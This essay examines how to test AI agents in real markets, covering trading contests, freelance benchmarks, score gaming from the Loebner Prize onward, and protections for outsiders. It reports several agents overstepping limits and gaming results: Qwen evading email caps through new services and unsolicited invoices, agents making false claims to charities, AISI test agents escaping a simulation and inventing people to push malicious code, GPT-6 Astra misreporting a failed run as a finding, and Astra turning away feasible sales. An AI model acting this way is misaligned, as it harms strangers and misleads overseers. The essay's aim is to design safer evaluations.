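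Grok 4.20 had the best result, a gain of 34.6 per cent in the contest where models could see their rivals. Its gain across all four contests was 12.1 per cent, which is a fairer summary because 34.6 per cent was the best of 32 results. ThinkAdvisor reports that Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, followed 11 such trading arenas. At least one model made money in every arena, but the median model made money in only two. Hearing only about each arena's winner could therefore lead us to think that AI models were good traders.

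The losses are more informative than the gains. If each of the 32 results had been a coin flip, six or fewer profits would occur about once in 3,700 tries. The results weren't independent, because the models traded the same few shares over the same two weeks, so the real odds are less extreme. Still, we'd expect losses from models that trade too often. Grok made 158 trades in the contest it won, and Qwen made 1,418. If each trade had cost $5, Qwen's fees would have totaled $7,090 of its $10,000.

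Short runs can reveal habits like this because a single run contains hundreds of trades but only one final balance. The habits may not last, though. Qwen had made just 43 trades in the first season, which it won. Different assets, rules or instructions could explain the change. According to Sina, Nof1 found that small changes in wording caused large shifts in how often models traded and how much they risked.

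If one sentence in the instructions changes how much an agent bets, the person who wrote it deserves some of the credit or blame for the agent's profit or loss. In ThinkAdvisor's report, Azhang says that language models "can't really make money by themselves" and need sophisticated software and data around them to have a chance. Nof1 gave them little of either in the first season. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* quotes Azhang admitting that the models handle series of numbers badly, although they received only numbers. If a future trading agent does make money, much of the profit may be due to the people who chose its data and wrote its risk controls.

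Anyone can check the first season's trades on a public blockchain, and Nof1 published the instructions, reasoning and orders from the later contests. Nof1 plans longer contests with baselines such as buying and holding, but its second full season had not begun by late November 2026.

### Completed jobs instead of profit

Another kind of test gives agents jobs that clients have already paid people to do, to see whether the agents' work would have been good enough. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, published in February 2025, used more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, for which people had earned $1 million in total. In some jobs the model had to fix a fault or add a feature, and software tests checked the result. In others it had to choose the best of several proposals, and OpenAI compared its choice with the original manager's. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did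 work worth about $400,000.

This differs from turning $100,000 into $1 million because no client paid the model and it didn't have to win any of the jobs. More than half of the $1 million was for choosing between proposals, but the freelancers who received that money had also written the code. The dollar total therefore overstates how much of the freelancers' work the model could do.

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. The median project took about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety. Human judges compare each agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which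 they rate the agent's work at least as good.

When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports higher scores less than eight months later. The project counts below are calculated from the percentages.

| Agent's model | Projects completed to a professional standard | Automation rate |
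| --- | --- | --- |
| Best at launch | 6 of 240 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 of 240 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 of 240 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 of 240 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 of 240 | 15.8% |

With 240 projects, luck matters less than in the business trials. Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 7.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference is probably real. The gap of about 2 points between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance.

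The rise from 2.5 per cent is due partly to better models and partly to a better scaffold. The Center for AI Safety added a second agent that criticises the first one's work until the second agent accepts it or the budget runs out. But the Center ran the agents itself, so people could not secretly help with a project.

The precision also depends on human judges. The Center built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models, but it then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent from people. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for tracking progress, but not for deciding whether a client would accept the work.

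Epoch AI, a research group, gave agents tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results as they would an employee's work. In October, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Every piece of work would still have been rejected or sent back for revision.

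GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models, and a reviewer who knew the subject had to catch the mistake. A client who pays only for finished work would have paid nothing for an output that met 65 per cent of the requirements. An employer who used it would have had to add the reviewer's wages to the computing bill.

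In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two newest leaders, and none met the standard for an employee. But Epoch had already removed one kind of task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The test therefore partly reflects what AI can't yet do, and scores may stay low even as Epoch can hand over more work to AI.

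All these tests measure the quality of work more precisely than profit does, because an agent can do excellent work and still lose money on advertising. But they leave out much of what an autonomous business has to do, because a person has already found the client, decided what the job is, gathered the files and agreed on a price before the agent starts. In the open-market trials, the agents had to do all of that themselves.

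When a test doesn't let an agent choose its jobs, it is also hard to tell whether the agent could make a profit. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the 240 projects were worth $144,000, or $600 each on average. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 use up to $150 of computing on each. If it used the full amount on every project, the 240 attempts would cost $36,000. If the 38 projects it completed paid the average price, they would bring in $22,800, for a loss of $13,200. But if Fable 5 could tell in advance which 38 it would complete and attempted only those, it would spend $5,700 and make a profit of $17,100.

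An organiser could test this by posting the jobs with their prices, charging each agent for computing and letting it choose which to take. The score would then depend on the agent's judgement of its own abilities as well as on its work. The operator would have to leave that choice to the agent, since picking the right 38 jobs is worth about $30,000. The agent would still not have to find its own clients.

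## Gaming the score

An agent games a score by exploiting a gap between what the score measures and what the organiser wanted to measure. If a challenge counts an app's users, for example, an agent can pay people to install it. Such a gap can exist even when the score is accurate and owes nothing to luck or hidden helpers.

Operators and agents can both game the score. An operator does it by designing an entry around a weakness in the rules before the run starts, while an agent finds the weakness itself during the run. If the operator wrote "pay people to install the app" into the instructions, the trick is human work, as a business plan from the operator would be. If the agent thought of it, the trick is the agent's own work and may even be ingenious, but it isn't evidence of the ability the organiser set out to test.

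### The Loebner Prize

Operators gamed the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the Turing test, many times. Hugh Loebner offered a gold medal and $100,000 for the first machine that could pass for human, according to Salon (2003). He also gave a smaller prize each year to the program that came closest.

*Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first contest, held in Boston in November 1991. Ten judges with no special knowledge of computers exchanged typed messages with six programs and two people, spending about seven minutes on each. They ranked all eight from least to most human, and the program with the highest average rank won $1,500. Each judge also marked where in the ranking they thought the computers ended and the people began, but this did not affect the prize.

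The prize committee knew that no program could pass a full Turing test, so it made the task easier with two rules. Each conversation had to stay on a single topic, which the program's author chose. The judges also had to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile".

Joseph Weintraub won by choosing "whimsical conversation" as the topic. His program picked out keywords, repeated the judges' sentences with the pronouns swapped and added unrelated remarks. These techniques came from ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, and often produced nonsense. But nonsense can pass for whimsy, so bad answers hardly counted against the program. Five of the ten judges classed it as human.

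After the contest, Shieber, who had been a referee, asked Weintraub how a judge could have exposed the program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see if the program repeated it later, and then asking the same question several times. Both would have broken the rule against trickery.

The organisers had also made mistakes more likely. They had planned to use four people but lost two to computer faults, and they had told the judges to expect at least two people. With only two left, a judge who followed that instruction couldn't class a person as a computer without also classing a computer as a person. Robert Epstein, who ran the contest, replied that this could have forced only two of the errors, but two is a quarter of the eight times judges took a program for a person.

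### Typing errors and a night cleaner

Entrants found other ways to make their programs look human without much understanding. Weintraub's program made typing errors and backed up to correct them, according to the mailing-list post *Turing test (UNCLASSIFIED)*. This helped because the judges saw every keystroke as it appeared. *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1996) describes several more tricks from an entrant's point of view.

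| Trick | Example | How it helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evasion | Changing the subject, or turning the judge's sentence into a question | The program didn't have to understand the judge |
| Typing errors | Typing a wrong letter, then correcting it | The judge seemed to be watching a person type |
| Slow typing | Replying so slowly that a judge could ask only one or two questions | The program had fewer chances to make a mistake |
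| An ignorant persona | A young child, or a barely literate cleaner who worked nights and missed prime-time television | The judge had a reason to excuse ignorance |

Thomas Whalen invented the cleaner for the 1995 contest, the first in which judges could ask about anything and use trick questions. The programs did much worse than before, but the contest still had to have a winner, and Weintraub won again. Whalen thought his program had lost because it didn't make unrelated remarks as Weintraub's did. He also found that judges disliked hearing "I don't know".

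Hutchens prepared for the 1996 contest by studying transcripts of earlier ones. He wanted to show that something was wrong with the contest by winning it with little work, so he gave himself one month to build a program called HeX. It won that year's prize. HeX first searched for a prepared reply. If it found none, it checked for common trick questions, such as sums and made-up words, and answered those with a joke. Otherwise, it generated babble or worked the judge's words into one of hundreds of templates.

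Lifting the restrictions didn't end the gaming, because Hutchens could prepare for the new questions too. A harder test would have to use kinds of questions that entrants had never seen, much as DARPA kept its desert route secret.

### Shieber's criticism and Loebner's reply

Shieber argued that the contest had no clear scientific purpose. Turing's argument for the test depended on letting the judge ask about anything, so a restricted version proved very little. The restrictions were also hard to apply. The committee suggested allowing whatever a judge might say to a stranger on a plane. On the topic of Washington, a judge could ask whether the city had any zoos but not whether it was bigger than a breadbasket. Shieber wondered whether a judge could ask about marmosets in Washington, or only about marmosets in the Washington zoo.

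Shieber also compared the contest to an imaginary prize, set up in 1492, for the highest human-powered flight of each year. A man with springs on his shoes wins the first year. Nobody can invent the wing in twelve months, so the next year everyone builds bigger springs. Shieber wrote that "bigger springs had prevailed" when Weintraub's program won again in 1992, with "men vs. women" as its topic.

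Yet Shieber thought Weintraub "heartily deserved to win" for finding the loophole. That seems right to me as far as the contest's rules go, since Weintraub had followed them.

In *Why a Loebner Prize*, Loebner replied that his main aim was to get people to try the Turing test after decades of discussion. He argued that entrants were competing with each other rather than with an ideal program, and that a weak winner would encourage others to enter. He insisted on a guaranteed yearly prize so that entrants could plan long projects. He added that even work on springs might be useful, since Mozart had complained of a painful coach ride to Vienna in 1781.

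The guarantee is a weaker answer than it looks. It gives a programmer time to work on a fundamental advance, but anyone who spends five years on one will probably lose five prizes to people who use shortcuts. Loebner (2003) gave a better answer to the complaint about restricted topics, pointing out that the "horrible rule" was gone and asking how the contest now differed from the one Turing described.

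Entrants still felt pressure to pretend to be human. In *My Loebner Prize Contest 2008 Reflections*, the programmer of the chatbot Chip Vivant describes trying to win without pretending. Chip would answer simple questions properly, such as whether an orange is bigger than the moon, and would admit to being a bot. The main organiser warned that this admission would probably hurt Chip's chances, and Loebner called it a "show stopper". The programmer then made Chip dodge the question and added many prepared replies. Chip still didn't reach the final, though early bugs may have been the reason.

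### A $5 sale and 50 paid testers

In the business trials, the agents found the tricks themselves. In Bottleneck Labs' trial of seven models, Grok 4.5 paid itself $5. If Bottleneck Labs had counted the payment and ranked the agents by revenue, Grok would have come first, because the other six earned nothing. Ranking by profit removes the advantage, because the $5 came from Grok's own account. The payment may also have been innocent, since a shopkeeper might buy something from a new website to check that the checkout works.

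GPT-5.6 Sol's $99.50 campaign, which paid people to try the GutCheck app and buy it, is harder to excuse. Bottleneck Labs reports that the agent placed an order for 50 testers to raise the user count. *GPT-5.6当老板* (褚, 2026) adds that the run ended before the testing service could send them the app. If all 50 had installed it, GutCheck would have finished with 116 users, nearly double the 61 it started with, instead of 66.

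Bottleneck Labs had encouraged this. According to 褚, its full instructions said that the company would close for good unless revenue and users grew significantly within 24 hours. They also made any unspent money worthless and ruled out results after the deadline. The agent therefore lost nothing by spending money on testers, and it didn't matter whether they ever opened the app again. Some online critics compared this arrangement to an office that loses next year's budget if it doesn't spend this year's. Others replied that the agent could have reported that the goal was out of reach.

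Both points are fair, but they lead to different conclusions about who was responsible for the trick. The agent thought of buying testers, but people wrote the instructions that made doing so attractive. Bottleneck Labs could test how much the instructions mattered by running the agent several times with the original wording and several times with a plain request to build a lasting business. If the agent bought testers only under the original wording, the instructions would be largely to blame.

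An agent can inflate its reputation as well as its counts. Qwen 3.8 gave a software developer a free review in exchange for a post on X, and the developer wrote that the service was useful. Many ordinary businesses do this, but an organiser who measured quality by public praise would have to exclude that post.

### Was Astra's inaction gaming?

GPT-6.2 Astra came first in Make Me a Million-Bench without making a sale, because it lost the least money. But keeping money in the bank is sometimes the right business decision, and an investor would rather get back $911 of every $1,000 than the $797 Fable returned on average.

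The short trial also made caution more attractive. Suppose it costs $200 in advertising to find a business that earns $10 a day. The business repays that in 20 days, so the search makes sense in a year-long run but not in one that ends after 77 hours.

Still, Astra's decision looks more like excessive caution than good judgement, given the pessimism Andon Labs saw behind it. According to Faisal, one customer it turned away was a Santa actor who was available within the 24-hour delivery window. Refusing a sale it could have fulfilled would not exploit the ranking or, in most cases, raise profit.

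Astra's reasoning would help settle whether it was gaming the ranking. If it expected advertisements to cost more than they brought in, it made a business judgement, even if a poor one. If it reasoned that its rivals would lose money and that it could win by doing nothing, it was gaming the ranking. Andon Labs' description better fits a business judgement. However, an operator could game the same ranking by entering an agent instructed to "spend nothing".

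Based on Andon Labs' results, including such an idle account as a baseline or requiring a minimum amount of trade would change the ranking as follows.

| Ranking by average profit | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As published | Astra (−$89) | Fable (−$203) | Neon (−$256) |
| With an idle account included | Idle account ($0) | Astra (−$89) | Fable (−$203) |
| At least one sale per model | Fable (−$203) | Neon (−$256) | Nobody |
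| At least five sales per model | Fable (−$203) | Nobody | Nobody |

The baseline does not change the models' ranking, but it shows that none of them deserved to win. An organiser could then withhold the prize, as DARPA did in 2004. Loebner had promised to pay somebody every year, so he could not withhold his.

Requiring a minimum amount of trade puts Fable first, but this rule is easier to game. An agent could meet a one-sale minimum by selling a sticker for $1, or by paying itself as Grok did. The rule would also push agents to trade when they had good reason not to. If the organiser mainly wants to test selling, it could make every agent spend the same $200 on advertising. That would make the comparison fairer, but people would be making one of the business's main decisions for the agents.

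### Friends and curious customers

Even a sale to a real person may reveal little about the product. Friends of the operator may buy to help, and strangers may buy because they like the idea of a shop run by an AI.

A few friends could change the result of a close contest. Astra's five businesses lost $566 less in total than Fable's, so Fable would have come first if friends had spent $570 at its businesses on things that cost almost nothing to deliver.

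An operator with enough money could pass Suleyman's test this way. They could pay their own agent $900,000 for nearly worthless goods, bringing its balance to $1 million, and take the money back after the run. At a card fee of 3 per cent, the scheme would cost about $27,000.

To catch this, the organiser has to trace the buyers, starting with the names and cards in the payment company's records. The organiser should also phone customers who place large orders to ask how they found the shop and whether anyone is paying them back. The rules should exclude purchases by related parties, meaning the operator, its staff, investors and relatives, and anyone they reimburse. It is fairest to remove both the revenue from such an order and the cost of fulfilling it, since the agent may not have known who was buying. Tracing will miss some friends of friends, so the organiser should be more suspicious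 of a business with three large customers than of one with 300 small ones.

The buyers in Make Me a Million-Bench were probably strangers because they all came through Google Ads, but a friend could also have clicked on an ad.

Purchases made out of curiosity need a different check, because the buyers are real and have no tie to the operator. The simplest precaution is to delay publicity. Andon Labs waited until the run had ended to publish its results, with links to all 15 websites. Any sales after publication would be much harder to interpret, since readers might buy something just to see what happens.

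An organiser can delay publicity without hiding the AI from customers, who may have good reasons to want to know about it. For example, a shop can state on its website that an AI runs it but not send out a press release. The organiser could also show the notice prominently to half the visitors, chosen at random, and less prominently to the rest, but this takes many visitors. If 40 out of 1,000 bought with the prominent notice and 25 out of 1,000 with the less prominent one, the gap would be slightly under two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Fable's advertisements brought in only about 650 clicks.

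Repeat custom is a better sign in a long challenge. Someone may buy one mug for the novelty, but a customer who comes back for a third probably likes the mugs. The measure works badly for businesses like Same Day Funeral Programs, whose customers rarely need to buy again. There, the organiser could look at refunds and ask buyers whether they would recommend the business.

### Precise rules or a judge's discretion

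An organiser can try to prevent gaming by writing precise rules. Entrants then know what is expected of them, but they can also follow the rules exactly without serving their purpose, as Weintraub did with "whimsical conversation".

Loebner once gamed somebody else's prize. Hutchens recounts that the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who considered Loebner's contest an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign", offered $100 to anyone who could stop it. Loebner replied that the winner of the grand prize would end the contest, so Minsky would have to pay that person. He then declared Minsky a co-sponsor.

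The alternative to precise rules is to let a judge decide. DARPA's 2003 driving rules let the chief judge change or interpret them at any time. One listed reason was to exclude attempts to win "without demonstrating the desired technical achievement". DARPA gave the example of an enormous vehicle that drives in a straight line and crushes everything in its path. The chief judge could also relax a rule that happened to ban a promising idea. With precise rules alone, organizers would have to rewrite them in both cases.

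The case against discretion is that entrants can't foresee how a judge will use it. A team may spend a year on a design and learn at the end that the judge considers it a trick. Teams may therefore avoid unusual designs, including good ones. Discretion can also favour some entrants over others, deliberately or not. A judge may be slower to see a trick in the work of a famous laboratory, and an organiser that sells one of the competing models has a conflict of interest.

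The Loebner Prize shows how badly changing a challenge's requirements can go. Loebner (2001) wrote that after the prize committee resigned en masse, he added a requirement that the grand-prize winner handle sound and images as well as text. He recalled a "fire storm of protest". Hutchens complained that the requirement was far beyond any existing program and removed the main reason to enter. Loebner believed that Turing had meant the test to be broader, but people had been building programs for typed conversation.

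DARPA made its use of discretion more predictable by making many of its judgement calls early. Each team had to submit a paper describing its vehicle. DARPA replied within 14 days, and teams could revise and resubmit rejected papers until the deadline. Organisers of agent challenges could review scaffolds and instructions in the same way, which would catch an operator's tricks before anyone wasted months on them.

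Early review can't catch a trick that an agent invents halfway through a run, so the organiser needs some discretion afterwards, but it can limit the judge to correcting the score. Bottleneck Labs did this when it left Grok's $5 out of the revenue and said so, which let readers add it back if they disagreed. A panel could decide harder cases from traces with the names of the model and operator removed, though an agent's writing style may reveal which model it is. The panel should publish its reasons, and the organiser can turn them into written rules for the next round, such as "an agent's payments to itself are not revenue".

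## Protecting outsiders during real-world tests

When Grok 4.5 paid itself $5, it risked only the accuracy of a score. Other money-making ideas in the same trial affected people who had never heard of it. This is hard to avoid in an open-market run, because people who had agreed to take part would behave differently. An organiser can protect these outsiders, but nearly every protection makes the run less like real business or brings back human involvement. An agent that can deal only with volunteers no longer has to find customers. If an employee reads every email before it goes out, the employee is choosing which of the agent's ideas to try.

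### Spam and unordered invoices

The seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' trial sent 2,797 emails in 72 hours. Grok collected about 780 job-seekers' addresses from threads on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and used them to advertise its CV service. One recipient complained on the forum of getting about three emails a day.

Qwen 3.8 emailed the owners of software projects until its email provider limited its sending. It then bought a subscription to a second email service and sent 113 more messages before that service blocked it. Next, it turned to Stripe invoices, because Stripe emails them to customers itself. Qwen considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, but decided it was fine because the recipients had already received a free review. It sent 50 invoices for between $49 and $599 each, totaling $12,350. Grok also used Stripe invoices to get around its email limit,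 billing strangers another $81.

No stranger paid any money. If each email took half a minute to read and delete, the agents used up about 23 hours of other people's time, which is a limited harm. The worse problem is that Bottleneck Labs learned what was happening from recipients' complaints, which led it to halt Qwen's run and void the invoices.

### The AI Village's thank-you notes

The AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, has given agents computers, email accounts and open-ended goals since April 2025. The project's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how its Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks in autumn 2025. The agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

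Most of the emails contained false claims. The charity Heifer International had declined to use a tool the agents built to check whether people qualify for benefits. One agent described this as "social proof", and later emails claimed that Heifer had validated the tool and was using it around the world.

On Christmas Day the agents' goal was "Do random acts of kindness". Claude Opus 4.5 found the email address of Rob Pike, who co-created the programming language Go, in the record of a code change and sent him a six-paragraph thank-you note. Pike wrote publicly that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious* quotes the project's own summary, which mentions "hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers" and complaints from two more, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum.

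The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the episode from the project's public logs. He objected less to the agents' mistakes than to letting them write to strangers without human review. He argued that taking up a stranger's time should remain a human decision. Adam Binksmith, who co-created the AI Village, replied that the team had now told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email, and probably should have done so when the agents began writing to charities. He defended giving them email accounts, arguing that nobody can see how agents handle real tasks if they can't reach the real world. He also thought the emails had wasted very little time.

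Binksmith is right about the time if we count only one project. But agents in a thousand projects could find Pike's address just as easily, and a thousand thank-you notes would make his inbox useless. Willison's remedy would prevent that, but only by involving a person in every email.

### A cybersecurity test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described a more serious case in its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI was measuring how well agents could break into a simulated network. It had given them open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

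In the worst run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. A human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI thinks they deceived people because they were pursuing a hard task persistently, and in some runs a faulty prompt had made the task look impossible within its intended limits. This should worry anyone designing a business challenge, because "Make $1 million in a few months" may also be impossible by honest means. Bottleneck Labs had also told GPT-5.6 Sol that the company would close unless revenue grew within a day.

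AISI concluded that it and other testers should justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, monitor runs as they happen, and design tests on the assumption that the agent may exceed its limits. AISI paused its riskiest tests and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), resumed most of its testing around the start of October after making these changes.

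AISI also replayed the scenario and, in a further report that month, found that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks (AISI, 2026). Instructions sometimes work, as the AI Village's agents changed their behaviour when their organisers told them to stop emailing strangers. But an organiser who relies on instructions is trusting the agent being tested to follow them.

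### Simulation, volunteers and a capped market

An organiser can release an agent in stages, starting with a simulation, where nobody can get hurt. The simulation should include strangers with email addresses. The organiser should count how many of them the agent spams or bills, and should not let an agent that bills them move on to tests involving real people.

A few trial runs aren't enough, because dangerous behaviour can be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs. If an agent misbehaves at that rate, there is about a 31 per cent chance that five simulated runs will show no misbehaviour, but with 20 runs the chance falls below 1 per cent.

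This assumes that the agent behaves the same way in a simulation as in the world, which may not be true. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the AI Village's review of its first nine months, notes that by late 2025 agents often assumed they were in a test. It quotes one whose reasoning gave the date "in this simulation" while it was working on the real internet. An agent could therefore behave well in a simulation because it suspects that someone is watching, and then harm real people because it thinks they are fictional. AISI could not establish to what extent its agents had believed they were in a fictional scenario.

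The next stage is a sheltered run, in which customers have agreed to take part but may tease the agent or favour it. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes seven office vending machines where people tried to trick each agent several times on most days. Andon Labs accepted some loss of realism because it wanted the free safety testing. The AI Village's agents made about $200 selling merchandise, often to people who followed the project.

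An organiser could get shoppers' consent without inviting pranks or sympathy for the AI agents by hiding which shops the agents run. The organiser could recruit 500 shoppers, give each of them $50, and let them spend it at any of twenty online shops or keep it. The shoppers would know that agents run some of the shops and people run the rest. The shops run by people would supply a baseline. This test would not measure whether an agent can find its own customers, because the organiser would recruit them.

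Only the last stage tests that. In this stage, the organiser can limit the possible damage by capping the number of customers, the size of an order and the number of messages per hour. These caps rule out some businesses. A shop that may serve only 50 customers can't make enough money from cheap goods with thin margins, so a capped run will favour agents that sell a few expensive services.

### Limits on money and promises

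A spending limit on a payment card needs no human judgement once the organiser has set it. In the second phase of the lunchroom shop, Anthropic relied on human approval instead. *Project Vend* (2025) explains that the agent had no means of paying, so that it would always check with a human before buying anything. Human approval is safer than a card limit because a person can spot a foolish purchase of any size, but it is much worse for a test of autonomy.

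A limit on spending doesn't limit what an agent can charge or promise. Qwen had $300 and billed strangers for about 41 times as much. In one of Andon Labs' office shops, a customer talked the agent into selling $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and the agent then let him pay the $1,000 with that credit. During the same promotion, it agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. Andon Labs' customers were having fun, and the agent later cancelled the promotion's orders after asking the company for guidance, but members of the public might have expected to receive the truck.

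The organiser therefore has to cap the total value of invoices, unfilled orders and store credit as well as cash. A payment system can enforce most of these limits, for instance by blocking invoices to anyone who hasn't placed an order, but no card limit can stop an agent from promising a truck in an email.

### Cold outreach, disclosure and refunds

A ban on contacting strangers would have prevented most of the harm in the business trials. Andon Labs imposed such a ban in Make Me a Million-Bench. But human founders contact strangers all the time, and US law allows a business to email them if the message is honest about its sender, includes a postal address and lets people opt out. A total ban would also have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from asking Jeffrey Roberts whether it could mention its app in his support group, a polite request that did no harm.

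A small quota is probably better. If each agent could email five strangers a day, with no follow-ups, seven agents could send at most 105 such emails in three days instead of thousands, and the message to Roberts would still go out.

The organiser shouldn't rely on the agent's instructions to enforce the quota, since an email provider can enforce it. Nylas (2026), which sells email accounts for agents, describes rules that reject a message to a blocked recipient before it leaves the system. But an agent with an open browser can get round these rules. Willison considered whether the AI Village should have disabled its agents' email, and realised that they could have signed up for a free account elsewhere. Qwen did roughly that, and then used invoices to send messages. The organiser therefore also has to block other mail services and define the ban to cover anything that reaches a stranger,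 by whatever route.

Telling people that an AI is writing to them affects the measurement less, although customers may buy out of curiosity or stay away. Disclosure does not replace consent. The email to Pike said it came from an AI system, but this did not calm him. The email was signed with the model's name, and Willison saw several people blame Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment. A useful notice names the organiser and gives the address of a human who can stop the run.

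Honesty may also give an agent no advantage. In September 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published a letter whose sender claimed to be an agent with $4.75 and 24 hours to turn it into $10. The sender said that its rules forbade it to claim to be human if anyone sincerely asked, but that websites' defences blocked it just as they block bots that hide what they are, which rewards concealment. Schneier could not confirm that an agent had written the letter on its own, but the complaint is plausible because a CAPTCHA gives an agent no way to identify itself as one.

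Easy refunds protect buyers' money with little loss of realism, because many human shops offer them. They should be automatic, because staff who decide who deserves a refund are running customer service. The organiser also needs a reserve to pay refunds when the agent has spent everything, and should deduct those payments from the agent's result. Some customers will abuse the policy by keeping a digital product and asking for their money back, so profits will look slightly worse than in an ordinary shop.

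The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that customers of Andon Market, the San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna, spent about two weeks exchanging emails over an order of mugs, which arrived broken. Money can't repair every such failure, and a refund would do little for a family whose funeral programmes came after the funeral. The organiser might reasonably keep agents out of trades where a late or wrong delivery matters that much, even though this removes one of the few kinds of business that have made sales.

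### People who work for an agent

Andon Market's staff face more risk than its customers do, because they depend on the shop for their income. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna watched its workers through security cameras, saw one using a phone during a quiet hour and tightened the rules in the staff handbook. Luna's judgement as an employer is patchy in other ways. It once tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while working through a website's list of countries. In Anthropic's lunchroom, Claudius offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, until an employee said it had no authority to hire.

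Andon Labs protects its two shop workers by employing them itself. Fortune (2026) reports that they have guaranteed pay and full legal protection, although Luna, the AI agent, chose them. This is the right arrangement, provided the wages still count as a cost to the shop. Unlike a human owner, though, the agent can't cut pay to save a failing business.

Dismissals are harder to handle. The Next Web reports that Luna has fired a worker, but only after somebody reminded it of its own rules. Whoever did so protected the worker but also did some of the managing that Luna had missed. An organiser could avoid the need to step in by letting the agent end a person's shifts in the shop but not their job. The organiser would keep paying the worker until their contract ended and would charge the shop only for a normal notice period.

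### Who is bound by an agent's contracts

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't owe anybody money. If it makes a contract, the contract normally binds the person or company the agent acts for. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which almost every US state has adopted, an "electronic agent" can form a contract even if no human read the contract or knew of or reviewed the agent's actions.

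Companies can't easily blame their software. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case concerned a false statement, but a test organiser should expect to be held responsible for contracts its agent makes as well.

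Not every promise is enforceable. A stranger invoiced for work they never ordered owes nothing, because they never agreed to pay. A customer who knows that a $1 price for a Cybertruck is a mistake probably can't enforce the deal. What counts as a known mistake is less clear when software makes the deal. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had knowingly taken advantage of an error, it looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software. That test works for programs that follow fixed rules, but a language model may offer a price that no programmer considered, so courts will have to look at something other than the programmer's knowledge.

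Some contracts are illegal no matter who makes them. Claudius and the agent acting as its chief executive were about to agree to buy onions the following January at a fixed price when an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. By doing a lawyer's job, the employee kept the shop from breaking the law.

In a trial like Bottleneck Labs', one company writes the rules, sets up the agent and opens its accounts, so it is the obvious party to hold responsible. Responsibility is less clear in a contest with outside entrants, because the operator builds the agent while the organiser may hold the bank account. Customers shouldn't have to work out which of them to sue, so the rules can name one company as the seller in every sale and require it to put its name on every receipt and carry insurance.

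Liability also affects how much people interfere. An operator who might have to pay for $49,000 of store credit has a strong reason to watch the agent and quietly correct it, but one who will never pay anything has no reason to build a careful agent. A fair compromise is for the organiser to insure the large losses and take a deposit of, say, $5,000 from each operator for the small ones.

### Stopping a run without steering it

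Oversight can compromise a test of autonomy, because anyone who can intervene can also help the agent. Allowing the organiser to halt a run but not steer it mostly solves this problem, since a halt contributes no product, price or advice that could turn a bad business into a good one. DARPA used the same arrangement in its desert races, where it alone controlled the vehicles' emergency stop.

The trials so far have often relied on people steering the agents. Andon Labs found that its agents did better when staff or friendly customers reminded them to make a profit and to consider whether their plans were feasible. The AI Village's message about unsolicited email was a decent thing to send, but it was steering too. An organiser who has to correct an agent during a scored run should end that run and start a new one with the corrected instructions, so that readers know which instructions produced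 each result.

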